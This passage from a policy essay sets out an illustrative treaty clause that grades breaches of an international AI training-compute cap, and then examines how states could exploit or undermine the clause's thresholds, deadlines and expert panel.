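The Syrian case suggests letting technical experts decide whether a breach happened and how large it was, and leaving the response to governments. The agreement also needs to require governments to report violations on their territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a host government can reasonably be expected to discover such a violation sooner than an international inspector. If State A failed to report a company's run in time, State B could hold it responsible for that failure without proving that State A had ordered the run.

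### A sample clause

The clause below is an illustration and comes from no existing draft. Its numbers are guesses.

> **Illustrative clause: grades of breach**
>
> 1. *Minor breach.* A training run in a party's territory exceeds the cap by no more than 10%, or the party submits its register up to 30 days late, and in either case the party reports the fault within 14 days. The party shall hand over its records and correct the cause within 30 days. Other parties shall not take countermeasures during that time.
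> 2. *Serious breach.* A run exceeds the cap by more than 10%, a party has an undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a party does not report or correct a minor breach in time, or it commits three minor breaches in two years. The party shall switch off the chips concerned and admit inspectors within 24 hours. Other parties may withhold chip exports until inspectors certify the repair.
> 3. *Material breach.* A run exceeds ten times the cap, a party bars inspectors for more than three days, or it does not repair a serious breach within 30 days. Any other party may suspend the cap on seven days' notice, but shall continue to declare its chips and admit inspectors.
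> 4. *Decision.* Five technical experts, none of them a national of the accused or complaining party, shall grade the breach within ten days. Their decision stands unless two-thirds of the other parties vote to overturn it.
> 5. *Relation to general law.* These rules replace Articles 60 and 65 of the Vienna Convention for breaches of this agreement. If the experts miss their deadline, those articles apply.

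Under this clause the company that exceeded the cap by 5% has committed a minor breach, as long as its government reports it. State A's hidden data centre is a serious breach whatever the chips were computing, so State B would not have to prove that they had trained anything. If State A kept the site closed, the breach would become material after three days.

### What speaks against the clause

Governments could treat the 10% allowance as part of the cap. A government could plan a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, report it as a miscalculation and do the same the following year before a third report made the breach serious. A smaller allowance would leave less room for this but catch more honest mistakes, and inspectors who estimate a run from outside may not be able to measure it more precisely than 10%.

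The line between serious and material breaches would also become outdated. On the threefold yearly trend, a run of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years after signature would match a run of 10^25 FLOP at signature. The smaller run would count as little more than a minor breach, although the run it matched would have deserved the strongest response. The parties could revise the numbers, but whoever controlled the revisions could also weaken the rules. In the later version of the MIRI draft, the United States and China can amend the whole agreement without the other parties' consent.

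Ten days gives five experts little time to examine a data centre, but 4,000 chips at half use could perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP before they reported. The parties could require State A to switch the chips off as soon as State B complained, but then any party could close a rival's data centre for ten days with a false accusation.

The United States and China are also unlikely to let foreign experts judge their conduct if overturning a judgment would take the votes of two-thirds of the other parties. If either insisted on a veto, paragraph 4 would fail in the same way as the two-member council.

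The list also has gaps. If State A secretly discovered a much better training method and used it in runs below the cap, none of the three tiers would cover it. The drafters could close this gap by adding "any other act that seriously damages the purpose of this agreement" to the third tier, but the parties would again have to agree on what counts as serious damage.
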